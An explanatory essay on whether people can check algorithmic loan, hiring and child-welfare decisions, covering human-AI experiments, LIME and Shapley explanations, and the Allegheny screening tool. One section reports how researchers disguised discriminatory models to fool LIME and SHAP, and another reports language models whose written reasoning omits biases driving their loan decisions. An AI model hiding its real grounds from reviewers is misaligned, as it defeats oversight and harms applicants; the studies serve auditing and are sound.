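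The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI with explanation shown at once | AI with one of the three interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
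| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

On meals where the AI was wrong, the three interfaces more than tripled the share of correct picks, but people without AI did much better still. Participants who decided first started in the same position as people without AI. Since results did not differ significantly between the three interfaces, many of these participants had probably found the right ingredient and then dropped it when the AI disagreed. The lack of a significant difference also means the study doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

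Across all the meals, the interfaces did not change accuracy compared with showing the explanation at once. Participants also accepted them less readily because they found them more complex. People who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, tended to do worse on meals where it was wrong. For the complete task, including the replacement, only people who enjoy demanding thinking improved significantly on those meals. If a bank let its staff choose the interface, they might therefore choose one that leads them to catch fewer errors.

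In a trial run before the third apartment experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price, saw the model's prediction and revised their estimate before moving on to the next. Those who could see the two-feature formula soon gave first estimates closer to the model's predictions, which they had not yet seen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had learned the prices per bathroom and per square foot and were applying them. A reviewer who uses the same interpretable score every day could easily do the same, and her supposedly independent first judgment would then repeat the score's mistakes.

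### What hundreds of experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences with Hedges' g, which expresses them in standard deviations.

People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either result. The experiments varied widely, so an average near zero could include both cases where an explanation helped, as with the drawn maze routes, and cases where it misled people.

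Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). In one study, people classified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. With the same interface and an equally accurate AI, people identifying fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore advice about it.

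This is discouraging for a loan officer who predicts defaults less accurately than the score does. But she may have private information, such as a card statement, whereas participants in the apartment, maze and meal studies had only the information on the screen.

The same pattern appears with newer AI systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images and includes language models. People using these systems again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the smaller set of results that also measured the AI alone, people using AI did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

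In the newer analysis, unlike the earlier one, people gained more from an AI when it gave explanations. They didn't necessarily catch more of its errors. The analysis compares them with people working alone, and as Bansal and colleagues pointed out, explanations can improve that result just by making people agree more often with an AI that performs better than they do. The finding is also exploratory, because studies that used explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

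### Trained staff and auditors

Rudin could fairly reply that most of these experiments test novices who look at a model only briefly, unlike her engineers in New York. Professionals who used the same score for years would have time to learn its weaknesses, and the coefficients might no longer distract them after many cases.

The two meta-analyses do not settle this question. In the 2026 analysis, people recruited from online job marketplaces gained less from AI than other participants, which suggests that experiments with them may understate what trained staff can do. The 2024 analysis, which included studies of doctors and students, found no significant difference between participant types. Neither result is specifically about professionals using an interpretable model. The experiments measured accuracy, not whether people's corrections were fairer to one group than another.

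Rudin's reply is more convincing when applied to people who examine a model before anyone uses it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew how to make their model fail because they could read its formula. They saw that it added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever else the apartment had, and designed apartment 12 around that. Testing the model on past sales would probably not have exposed the problem, since their data contained no real apartment with such a layout for which both versions of the model were equally wrong.

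Shen would answer that an auditor could find the same flaw by running the model, changing one bathroom to three and seeing the predicted price rise by $700,000. But the auditor would first have to think of trying three bathrooms with one bedroom.

Either way, the auditor can pass on what she learns to reviewers who never see the formula. The researchers did much the same with the red message in the fourth experiment. They knew from the coefficients which apartments the model would overvalue, so they could show the message next to those apartments.

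## What can be known about why a high-dimensional model gave its output

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see the flaw in their apartment model because it had at most eight coefficients. Nobody can read a model that combines thousands of account transactions this way, so a bank that uses one may rely on software that produces a short explanation of each output. The bank can check some narrow claims about the model exactly, for example that lower card use would have turned a refusal into an approval. Establishing which inputs caused the refusal is much harder, and the bank's answer on whether race was one of them can depend on the explanation method it uses.

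### Why many inputs defeat inspection

In the three-line loan score, each input adds points regardless of the others. In an opaque model, the effect of one input can depend on several others. High card use might matter little for someone with large savings and a great deal for someone who has just lost her job. A model with 130 inputs has 357,760 possible groups of three inputs. Most of these combinations probably don't matter, but a reviewer can't tell which ones do without checking them.

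One input can also substitute for another. An applicant's postcode and the shops where she uses her card may both carry information about her ethnicity. If the model has both, removing either one changes its output little, so someone who tests the model by removing one input at a time may conclude that neither matters.

Datta and colleagues note that one could explain a neural network by reporting all its weights, but people need something much shorter. A list of the five most important inputs out of several thousand is short enough, but it leaves out most of the calculation.

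### LIME

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe how LIME arrives at the simple formula that it uses to explain one case. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's record by adding random amounts to her figures, and runs the opaque model on each copy. It then looks for the weighted sum g that minimises

Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

where f(x′) is the opaque model's output for an altered copy x′, and π(x′) is larger for copies that are closer to the real applicant. Ω(g) is the number of inputs that g uses, so this term keeps the explanation short. The reviewer sees the weights in g.

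LIME's weights depend on how much the altered copies are allowed to differ from the applicant. Suppose the opaque model predicts a 40% risk of default for everyone with card use above 80% and a 10% risk for everyone else. The applicant's card use is 90%. If the copies range from 85% to 95%, the model's output never changes, and LIME gives card use a weight of zero. If they range from 60% to 100%, LIME gives it a large weight. Both formulas fit the model within their range, but an applicant considering paying off a third of her balance needs the one fitted to the wider range.

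### Shapley values

Shapley values come from a method published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among cooperating players. To explain a model's output, software treats the inputs as players and divides among them the difference between that output and the average output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) gives a credit example in which a model gave one borrower a default score of 1.00, when the average was 0.53. The loan's current unpaid balance accounted for 0.36 of the 0.47 difference.

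Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the general formula. The credit for input i, out of d inputs, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the output one would expect from knowing only those inputs. In other words, the software reveals the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and φᵢ is the average change in the expected output when it reveals input i.

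The calculation needs v for all 2^d sets of inputs, which is 256 sets for the eight facts about an apartment, about a million for 20 inputs, and about 1.4 × 10³⁹ for 130. Software such as SHAP, the best-known family of these methods, therefore often estimates the values from a sample of sets.

Shapley's method is the only way to divide credit that meets a short list of reasonable conditions, such as giving equal credit to two players who contribute equally to every group. But *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that the same output can have many different Shapley values, because researchers define v, the value of a group, in different ways. A model can't run on a record with missing inputs, so the software has to fill them in. The conditional convention uses values from people who share the known inputs, while the interventional convention uses values from everyone.

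### Whether the model used race

Suppose a model is given an applicant's area of town and race but uses only the area. It predicts a 30% risk of default for people in the east and 10% for everyone else. Half of the bank's applicants live in the east. Everyone in that half belongs to group B, and nobody in the other half does, so race is an exact copy of area. The average prediction is 20%. The prediction for an applicant from the east is 10 points above that, and the software has to divide those 10 points between area and race.

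| What is known about her | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| Area only | 30% | 30% |
| Race only | 30% | 20% |
| Area and race | 30% | 30% |

The conventions differ only in the third row. Under the conditional convention, an applicant from group B must live in the east, so the expected output is 30%. Under the interventional convention, the software draws her area from all applicants, half of whom live in the east, and gets 20%.

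The two inputs can be revealed in two orders. Under the interventional convention, revealing race changes nothing in either order, so area gets all 10 points. Under the conditional convention, whichever input is revealed first adds 10 points and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 5.

One explanation therefore attributes none of this applicant's higher risk to race, and the other attributes half. Both are correct about the model. If the bank changed her race but not her area, the output would stay the same, so race gets zero under the interventional convention. But everyone in group B gets the higher risk, and the conditional figure reflects that. As *Null importance* (2026) stresses, what a zero means depends entirely on the definition of v. A regulator who wants to know whether the formula contains race needs the interventional figure, while one worried about proxies for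 race would learn more from the conditional one.

The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years among 25,535 people in a US health survey. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index. The conditional convention still gave body mass index credit, because it correlates with the other inputs, while the interventional convention gave it none. Chen and colleagues think the conditional values could help reveal a model that depends on a sensitive attribute through other inputs, although checking the correlations directly would also work.

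Each convention has a weakness. Conditional credit depends on which inputs the analyst includes. In the loan example, adding a third copy, such as school district, would reduce race's credit from 5 points to 3.3 without changing any decision. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore produce different numbers. Interventional credit relies on the model's output for people who don't exist, such as members of group B who live in the west. This is harmless in the example because the model ignores race, but many models use several related inputs, and their outputs for impossible combinations may be close to arbitrary.

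Chen and colleagues reply that each convention suits a different purpose, so neither is wrong. They trained a model on data from LendingClub, a lending site, and set each applicant's most important inputs to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they ranked the inputs by interventional values than by conditional values. This was almost guaranteed, because for the kind of model they used, the interventional value is exactly how much the score changes when an input is set to its average. The conditional values did better at the scientific task of finding the 40 genes out of 1,000 that affected a simulated response to a drug.

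A bank could also split each Shapley value into a part due to the model and a part due to relationships between inputs, as *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) does, and report both. Race's 5 points would fall entirely in the second part, and a reviewer would learn more from the split than from either total. At a minimum, she needs to know which convention was used, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that every paper name it. The label "SHAP" isn't enough to identify the convention. According to Kumar and colleagues, a common version, KernelSHAP, is defined by the conditional convention but in practice computes something closer to the interventional one.

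### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. It is much like the statement that the CJEU suggested for customers.

Rudin objected that there are usually several such changes. The applicant with 90 points needs 30 more to reach the threshold of 120. She could reduce her card use by 30 percentage points, stay in her job for two more years, or buy a home. She could also stay in her job for one more year and reduce her card use by 10 percentage points. To determine which change is smallest, whoever sets up the software has to choose how many percentage points of card use count as much as a year of work. The number of alternatives grows quickly with the number of inputs. If changing any three of ten entries would reverse a decision, there are 120 equally small explanations.

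Some of the changes may also be impossible to make separately. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) criticises counterfactual methods for ignoring that a change in one input may cause a change in another. If the score also counted income, the bank might tell the applicant that she needed to earn more. She could then move to a better-paid job and lose the 80 points she received for spending four years in her old one.

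A counterfactual is easy to verify, because anyone with access to the model can run the model on the altered record. But the reviewer shouldn't treat the input that changed as the reason for the refusal, since changing any of several other inputs might also have reversed it.

### Methods that disagree about the same case

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations of the same loan decision, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal and another in which it counted against refusal.

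To measure how often explanation methods disagree, Krishna and colleagues applied six of them, including LIME and KernelSHAP, to models trained on several datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger for German loan data with 20 inputs, and stronger still for news articles, where each word is an input. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words in an article had the same rank in both explanations. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, but other methods that scored individual pixels hardly agreed at all.

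Two explanation methods can disagree and both be right. In the three-line loan score, each extra percentage point of card use lowers the score by one point. Suppose applicants use 40% of their limits on average and one applicant uses 10%. A method that measures the slope gives card use a value of −1, because using more would lower her score. Her Shapley value for card use is +30, because her lower use gives her 30 more points than the average applicant. A reviewer who saw only two coloured bars with opposite signs couldn't tell that both were right.

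Krishna and colleagues also showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. Most participants had used explanation methods in their work and they had only seven inputs to consider, so a loan officer would probably find the choice harder.

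One response is to train the model so that explanation methods agree, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does. The paper treats explanations as one signal to use alongside other checks. If the methods agreed, reviewers would not have to choose between explanations, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### A discriminatory model that looked innocent

Slack and colleagues showed that someone who wants to hide discrimination can build a model that deceives these methods. They disguised models that made every decision by race or gender alone. The data covered 6,172 defendants with COMPAS scores, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants.

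Before the models were disguised, LIME identified race as the only input that mattered. Afterward, it ranked an irrelevant input as most important in every test case from the COMPAS and communities data. In the German data, it ranked the size of the loan payments relative to income as most important, instead of gender, in 91% of cases. The disguise worked less consistently against SHAP. It succeeded in 84% of COMPAS cases, 85% of German cases and all the communities cases, but less often in a variant with two irrelevant inputs.

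The disguise is possible because both methods rely on the model's outputs for artificial people, who may look different from real ones. *SHLIME* (2025) is one attempt to make the methods harder to fool. An auditor could also use more than one method, since the disguises that worked on LIME did not work on SHAP.

A much simpler check, counting the decisions by race, would have exposed the discrimination. The disguised models that went undetected by LIME made exactly the same decisions about real cases as the openly discriminatory ones. In the COMPAS data, every Black defendant got one result and everyone else got the other. Counting wouldn't show whether the model used race itself or a close proxy, but the bank or court would have to investigate a gap that large anyway.

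### The impossibility theorems

Explanations can also fail without any intent to deceive. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that satisfy two conditions. The credits assigned to the inputs must add up to the difference between the output and the average output. And if a model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, each input's credit must depend only on its own curve. SHAP meets both conditions, as does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from a reference case to the real one.

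A simple example shows the problem. Suppose half of past applicants used none of their credit limit and half used all of it. Two models predict these risks of default:

| Card use | 0% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 20% |
| Second model | 20% | 35% | 30% | 25% | 20% |

For an applicant who uses 50% of her limit, both models predict a 30% risk, which is 10 points above the average of 20%. Card use therefore gets a credit of +10 in both. But reducing her card use to 40% would lower her predicted risk under the first model and raise it under the second. Someone who saw only the credit could not tell her whether the reduction would help or hurt.

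Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen with any method that meets the two conditions, whatever rule a person uses to interpret the credits. Suppose she uses them to judge whether the output would rise or fall if an input increased. Let specificity be her chance of answering "rise" when the output would rise, and sensitivity her chance of answering "fall" when it would fall, each for the model that is hardest for her. Then

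specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 50% for both, so she can't be sure of doing better than guessing. The same result applies to judging whether the model responds to an input at all.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that some of the cases that make up the average lie outside that range. It also assumes that the model comes from a family flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, and most methods describe them correctly.

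The theorem is about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether these methods do better on ordinary trained models, like one a bank might use. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and methods based on the local slope did much better on some tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images. There was no way to know beforehand which method would work for a given model.

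In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, explanations of tabular models kept most of the original models' accuracy. This seems to conflict with the results above, but both findings can be true because the credits an explanation assigns to inputs can add up to the right output without showing whether that output would rise or fall if an input changed. Such explanations may be adequate for a bank that wants to reproduce its model's predictions, but they may not tell applicants what to change, which is usually what applicants want to know.

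*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related impossibility for much simpler functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and proposes giving credit to groups of inputs. In the loan example, area and race together would get 10 points under either convention. This removes the arbitrary split, but the score no longer shows whether the formula contains race.

### What repeated runs can establish

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model enough times to find out. They can calculate how many runs are needed if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change as the inputs change. In their example, they want to know whether changing ten inputs by up to 5% could move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

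The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Under the same assumptions, one input would need five runs, and 20 inputs would need roughly 200 million. Repeated runs therefore suit a reviewer who already suspects a specific input, such as the missing card limit, but they can't rule out every combination of several thousand transactions.

### The reasons that language models give

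Before a language model decides on an application, it can write out its reasons in a chain of thought, which seems to give a reviewer the explanation they would want. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether these reasons include everything that affects the decision.

Researchers gave seven language models 1,336 job applications, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. Another language model proposed characteristics that might matter and rewrote each application in two versions that differed in one of them. The researchers looked for characteristics that changed the decision more often in one direction than the other, but that the models gave as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

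Researchers found unmentioned biases in every model they tested. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion instead of a majority one, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Gemma 3 27B approved loans 4.4 points more often when the application had a formal tone, and 4.8 points more often when it suggested good English. Every unmentioned gender effect favoured women, and every unmentioned effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities.

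A third of the effects are statistically weaker, with confidence intervals that include zero. The rewritten applications may also have differed in unintended ways, although the researchers discarded 42% of the proposed characteristics for this reason. All seven models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. Still, when the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain characteristics, their method detected 85% of these biases and always got the direction right.

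A reviewer who reads one file would be unlikely to notice such an effect. She would see a sensible comment about debt, which might even be a good reason for the decision. Removing the sentence about religion and running the model again wouldn't help much, because an average effect of 3.7 points can leave most individual decisions unchanged. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so a single changed decision might be due to chance. A reviewer could detect the bias only by comparing many pairs of applications.

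A model's stated reasons can also include a factor without showing whether it affected the output. One race-related characteristic appeared in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. Grok's responses about loans described such details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues think Grok is more transparent than the other models but still has underlying biases.

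Some researchers argue that written reasoning is useful for monitoring models because a model can't solve sufficiently complex tasks without it. Arcuschin and colleagues reply that this reasoning may be necessary and still omit some of what influenced the answer. A model also may not need much written reasoning to make a yes-or-no decision about a short application. Asking the model for a counterfactual explanation is also unreliable. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mayne and colleagues in which language models often proposed changes that were larger than necessary or too small to reverse the decision.

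### Reading a model's internal features

Researchers can also look inside a language model, which turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers. They search these numbers for a pattern that corresponds to a concept such as expertise, then strengthen or weaken the pattern and see whether the output changes. If it does, they have evidence that the pattern affects the output. The model's stated reasons or a simple correlation can't provide this evidence.

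*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found an internal pattern for expertise and showed that altering it changed how often models recommended hiring a candidate. The patterns that influenced hiring differed by race and gender even where the hiring decisions showed no clear difference. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) studied 29 models, which tended to favour women and Black candidates and penalise disabled ones. It linked these effects to alignment, the later stage of training that makes models more helpful and less offensive. Alignment moved the internal representation of disability towards lower odds of hiring, and those of race and gender towards higher odds. Karvonen and Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used internal features to study and reduce hiring bias.

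This is better evidence about a model's general tendencies than about one decision. A pattern that changes decisions when researchers strengthen it may have played little part in the refusal a reviewer is considering. The pattern's name is also the researchers' interpretation, so a pattern labelled "expertise" might partly represent confidence or social class. If a model represents two groups differently but treats them the same, it is unclear whether anyone has been harmed. The difference could lead the model to discriminate in other circumstances, or it could have no effect.

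The work also requires access to the model's internal numbers. A bank that uses a language model through a vendor's online service usually doesn't have that access, but it can still run thousands of paired applications through the model and count the decisions.

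## Evidence from child welfare screening

When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports that a child may be suffering neglect, call screeners and their supervisors decide whether the county should investigate the family. Since August 2016 they have had a risk score to help them, from a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. About 13% of the county's people are Black, but roughly half of the reports involve a Black child. Some researchers compared staff decisions with the tool's recommendations alone and found that staff reduced the racial disparity. Others compared staff who had the tool with staff who didn't and found that the tool reduced the disparity. Both findings can be right because they rest on different comparisons.

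### The tool and the people who use it

The tool uses linked public records about the people named in a report, such as earlier reports, court and jail records, and use of public mental health services. Race is not an input, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). The first version had two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest of all these scores. If one child scored 1 and 15 and a sibling scored 10 and 3, staff saw 15.

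When the foster care score was 18 or higher, the default was to investigate. The county called this default mandatory, but a supervisor could override it by documenting a reason. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that supervisors overrode it for 21% of the children involved. Later versions of the tool predict only foster care placement, and also recommend against investigating some low-scoring reports. State law requires the county to investigate alleged abuse whatever the score, so the studies of overrides cover the remaining reports, which are mostly about neglect.

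Staff saw a number or, in later versions, a label instead when one of the defaults applied. None of the studies mentions reasons being shown with the number or label. Before the launch, staff had three hours of training on how the model worked and how well it predicted, and the county published a list of the model's inputs. But a screener who saw a score of 16 couldn't tell which of the family's records had produced it.

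Staff therefore had to guess, and may have guessed wrong. Nine of the 13 staff whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed thought the tool gave families with long public agency records scores that were too high. One said that being on welfare raised a family's score. But according to the county's documentation, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families, compared with similar families who didn't receive them. A supervisor suggested that both could be true if families on welfare also had more of the records that do raise the score, such as mental health records.

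Staff also had information that the tool lacked. They had heard the allegation, which a caseworker said the tool ignored "even if it says, 'Dad killed Mom in front of the kids.'" They could also look up the family's records, although these contained hundreds of items, and they could usually see the child's race.

### When the score was wrong

For at least the first 17 months, a software fault gave some families the wrong score. Database queries sometimes returned zero for a type of record that the family did have. Most displayed scores were still right or close to right. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to test whether staff followed the tool blindly. It found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

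The staff paid some attention to the tool. In a longer version of the study, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared about 12,700 reports from before the launch with 10,900 from after it. Among reports whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, the share that staff investigated rose from 65% to 77%. Among the other reports, it fell from 61% to 49%.

Fogliato and colleagues then compared reports with the same correct score. When the screen showed too low a score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high as when it showed the right one. Staff who relied entirely on the screen would have investigated these reports less often. The odds were a fifth lower if the mandatory flag was also missing, but still higher than when the screen was right. A flag that appeared by mistake roughly doubled the odds, which would be automation bias, but this estimate is imprecise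 and wasn't statistically significant at the researchers' 1% threshold.

The fault could only delete records that a family had, so it did not affect families at random. Families with deleted records may have been at greater risk than others with the same correct score. There is some sign of this among investigated reports. Of those with the same correct score, reports whose displayed score was too low had 2.8 times the odds of leading to services for the family or the reopening of an old case. This could be because staff picked out the families who needed help, or because these families needed more help on average.

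Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) asked in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* whether experienced staff were better at correcting these scores. They studied 14,475 reports and compared those with the same displayed score, similar allegations and similar families. Staff investigated 12 percentage points more often when the displayed score was too low than when it was right. Raising the displayed score by about 11 would have had the same effect. When the score was too high, staff investigated about 4 percentage points less often than when it was right, so they seem to have corrected scores that were too high less than scores that were too low.

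Experience made no clear difference. For reports without a mandatory flag, the increase when the score was too low was 14 points among senior screeners, who had done the job before the tool existed, and 15 points among junior screeners, who had not. Junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely. Each extra point in the displayed score raised their rate of investigation by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for senior screeners.

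This is good evidence that reviewers can correct a model without knowing how it calculates its scores. A screener didn't have to realise that a score was wrong. If she had heard a worrying call and found three earlier reports in the file, she could decide to investigate regardless of the score. But screeners did not know about the fault while it lasted, so they corrected individual cases without finding the underlying problem. Listing the inputs next to the score might have helped, even without showing the formula, because "earlier reports: 0" would have contradicted the file.

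### Staff compared with the tool alone

Cheng and colleagues calculated what would have happened between August 2016 and May 2018 if the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more, which the screen labelled high risk, and nobody else. They compared this with what staff decided. In April 2022, after they had written the paper, the county told them that their data contained errors and sent a corrected file. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the calculations with the corrected data. The table shows the share of children investigated in both versions of the analysis.

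| | Original data: Black / white | Gap | Corrected data: Black / white | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% / 41.2% | 11.3 points | 50.5% / 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71.0% / 51.0% | 20.0 points | 67.9% / 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% / 52.8% | 9.0 points | 50.2% / 43.1% | 7.1 points |

After the correction, staff using the tool still had a smaller gap than the tool would have had alone, by about 11 points. This main result also doesn't depend on the cutoff of 15. With the corrected counts, the tool alone would have produced a gap of 14 points if the county had investigated everyone scoring 10 or more, and 12 points if it had investigated only the mandatory cases.

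The result on accuracy did not hold in the corrected data. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. In the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. Tossing a coin for each child would be right 50% of the time on this measure, so neither the tool nor staff did much better than chance.

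The measure is also doubtful, because an investigation affects what happens next. If staff did not investigate a child whom the tool would have flagged, nobody knows whether an investigation would have led to foster care. Staff also told Cheng and colleagues that they considered whether a child was in immediate danger, as well as the longer-term risk that the tool tries to predict. Stapleton and colleagues compare scoring staff on the tool's targets to judging a player at "a game they are not actually playing".

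### What staff said they did

In July 2021 the researchers watched staff and asked how they made decisions. One caseworker wanted to reject a report with a score of 20. The family had many earlier reports and had used public mental health services more than 50 times, but the child was already in custody, so investigating the home would achieve nothing. Another caseworker recommended investigating a single mother of four whose score was only 11. The report combined alleged drug use, young children, untreated dental problems and an earlier truancy case. The caseworker would have rejected it if it had contained only one or two of these.

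Staff disagreed about whether to consider race. Some said they never looked at it, but five caseworkers said they did because they believed people report Black families too readily. One described a 15-year-old white boy who needed nine root canals, and believed that his dentist had not reported the family because the boy was white.

Cheng and colleagues think these habits explain the smaller gap. Black families in the county tend to have more records with public agencies, so staff who discount long records will cancel more recommendations to investigate Black families, whether they mean to or not. The examples show that staff had sensible reasons for particular overrides. The examples are weaker evidence that these habits narrowed the gap, because the interviews took place three years after the period in the data, and the researchers had shown staff the statistics before asking them how they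 tried to make fair decisions.

### Whether random overrides would have had the same effect

Random overrides also shrink a gap, as in the earlier example of refused loans. The original 2022 figures can be used to check whether Allegheny's staff did better than random overrides would. Here, a child counts as flagged if the score was 15 or more.

| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
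| Flagged by the tool | 71% | 51% |
| Share of flagged children whom staff did not investigate | 31% | 35% |
| Share of unflagged children whom staff investigated | 45% | 40% |
| Investigated by staff | 61.8% | 52.8% |
| Investigated under random overrides | 60.0% | 54.9% |

Across both races, staff cancelled 33% of the flags and investigated 42% of the unflagged children. If they had chosen these cases at random, the 20-point gap would have shrunk to 20 × (1 − 0.33 − 0.42), or about 5 points. The actual gap was 9 points, so random overrides would have reduced it more than the staff did.

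Staff cancelled a slightly smaller share of flags for Black children than for white children, and investigated a larger share of unflagged Black children than of unflagged white children. These differences don't necessarily reflect prejudice, because Black and white children's scores differed within both the flagged and unflagged groups. Among flagged children, 52% of Black children and 44% of white children had scores high enough for a mandatory investigation. Unflagged Black children were also more likely than unflagged white children to have medium rather than low scores.

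Some of these apparent overrides came from screeners who followed the score they were shown. Cheng and colleagues used the corrected scores, but for most of the period staff could have been looking at wrong ones. A screener who followed a displayed score of 12 when the correct score was 16 is counted as having rejected the tool's advice.

The software fault gives better evidence that staff used judgment rather than choosing at random, because they responded to risks that the displayed score missed. But the fall from 20 points to 9 doesn't show that they recognised which recommendations were unfair to Black families.

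### Staff before and after the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff who had the tool with staff who did not, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool for the county and still work with it on other projects, as the paper discloses. The design is a difference-in-differences:

effect of the tool = (Black rate − White rate after the launch) − (Black rate − White rate before it)

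Before the algorithm launched, staff investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving White children. After the launch, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among reports with the same score and similar characteristics, the gap started at 6.4 points and fell by 3.1.

This shows the tool's effect only if the two rates would otherwise have moved in parallel. A campaign against racial disparities in the same year would break that assumption, and so would a change that mostly affected one group, such as the opioid crisis in White communities. Rittenhouse and colleagues adjusted for drug allegations, the type of person reporting and the children's ages, and found no consistent trend in the gap before 2016. The gap dropped sharply when the tool was introduced and then partly rebounded, though the drop lasted for the highest-scoring reports.

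Those reports also had the largest change in the gap, which fell by 6.0 points from 9.2 for scores of 18 to 20. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute this mainly to the default to investigate, so the tool seems to have reduced disparity most where it most restricted discretion. This may be partly because staff began to investigate high-risk White families whom they would previously have left alone.

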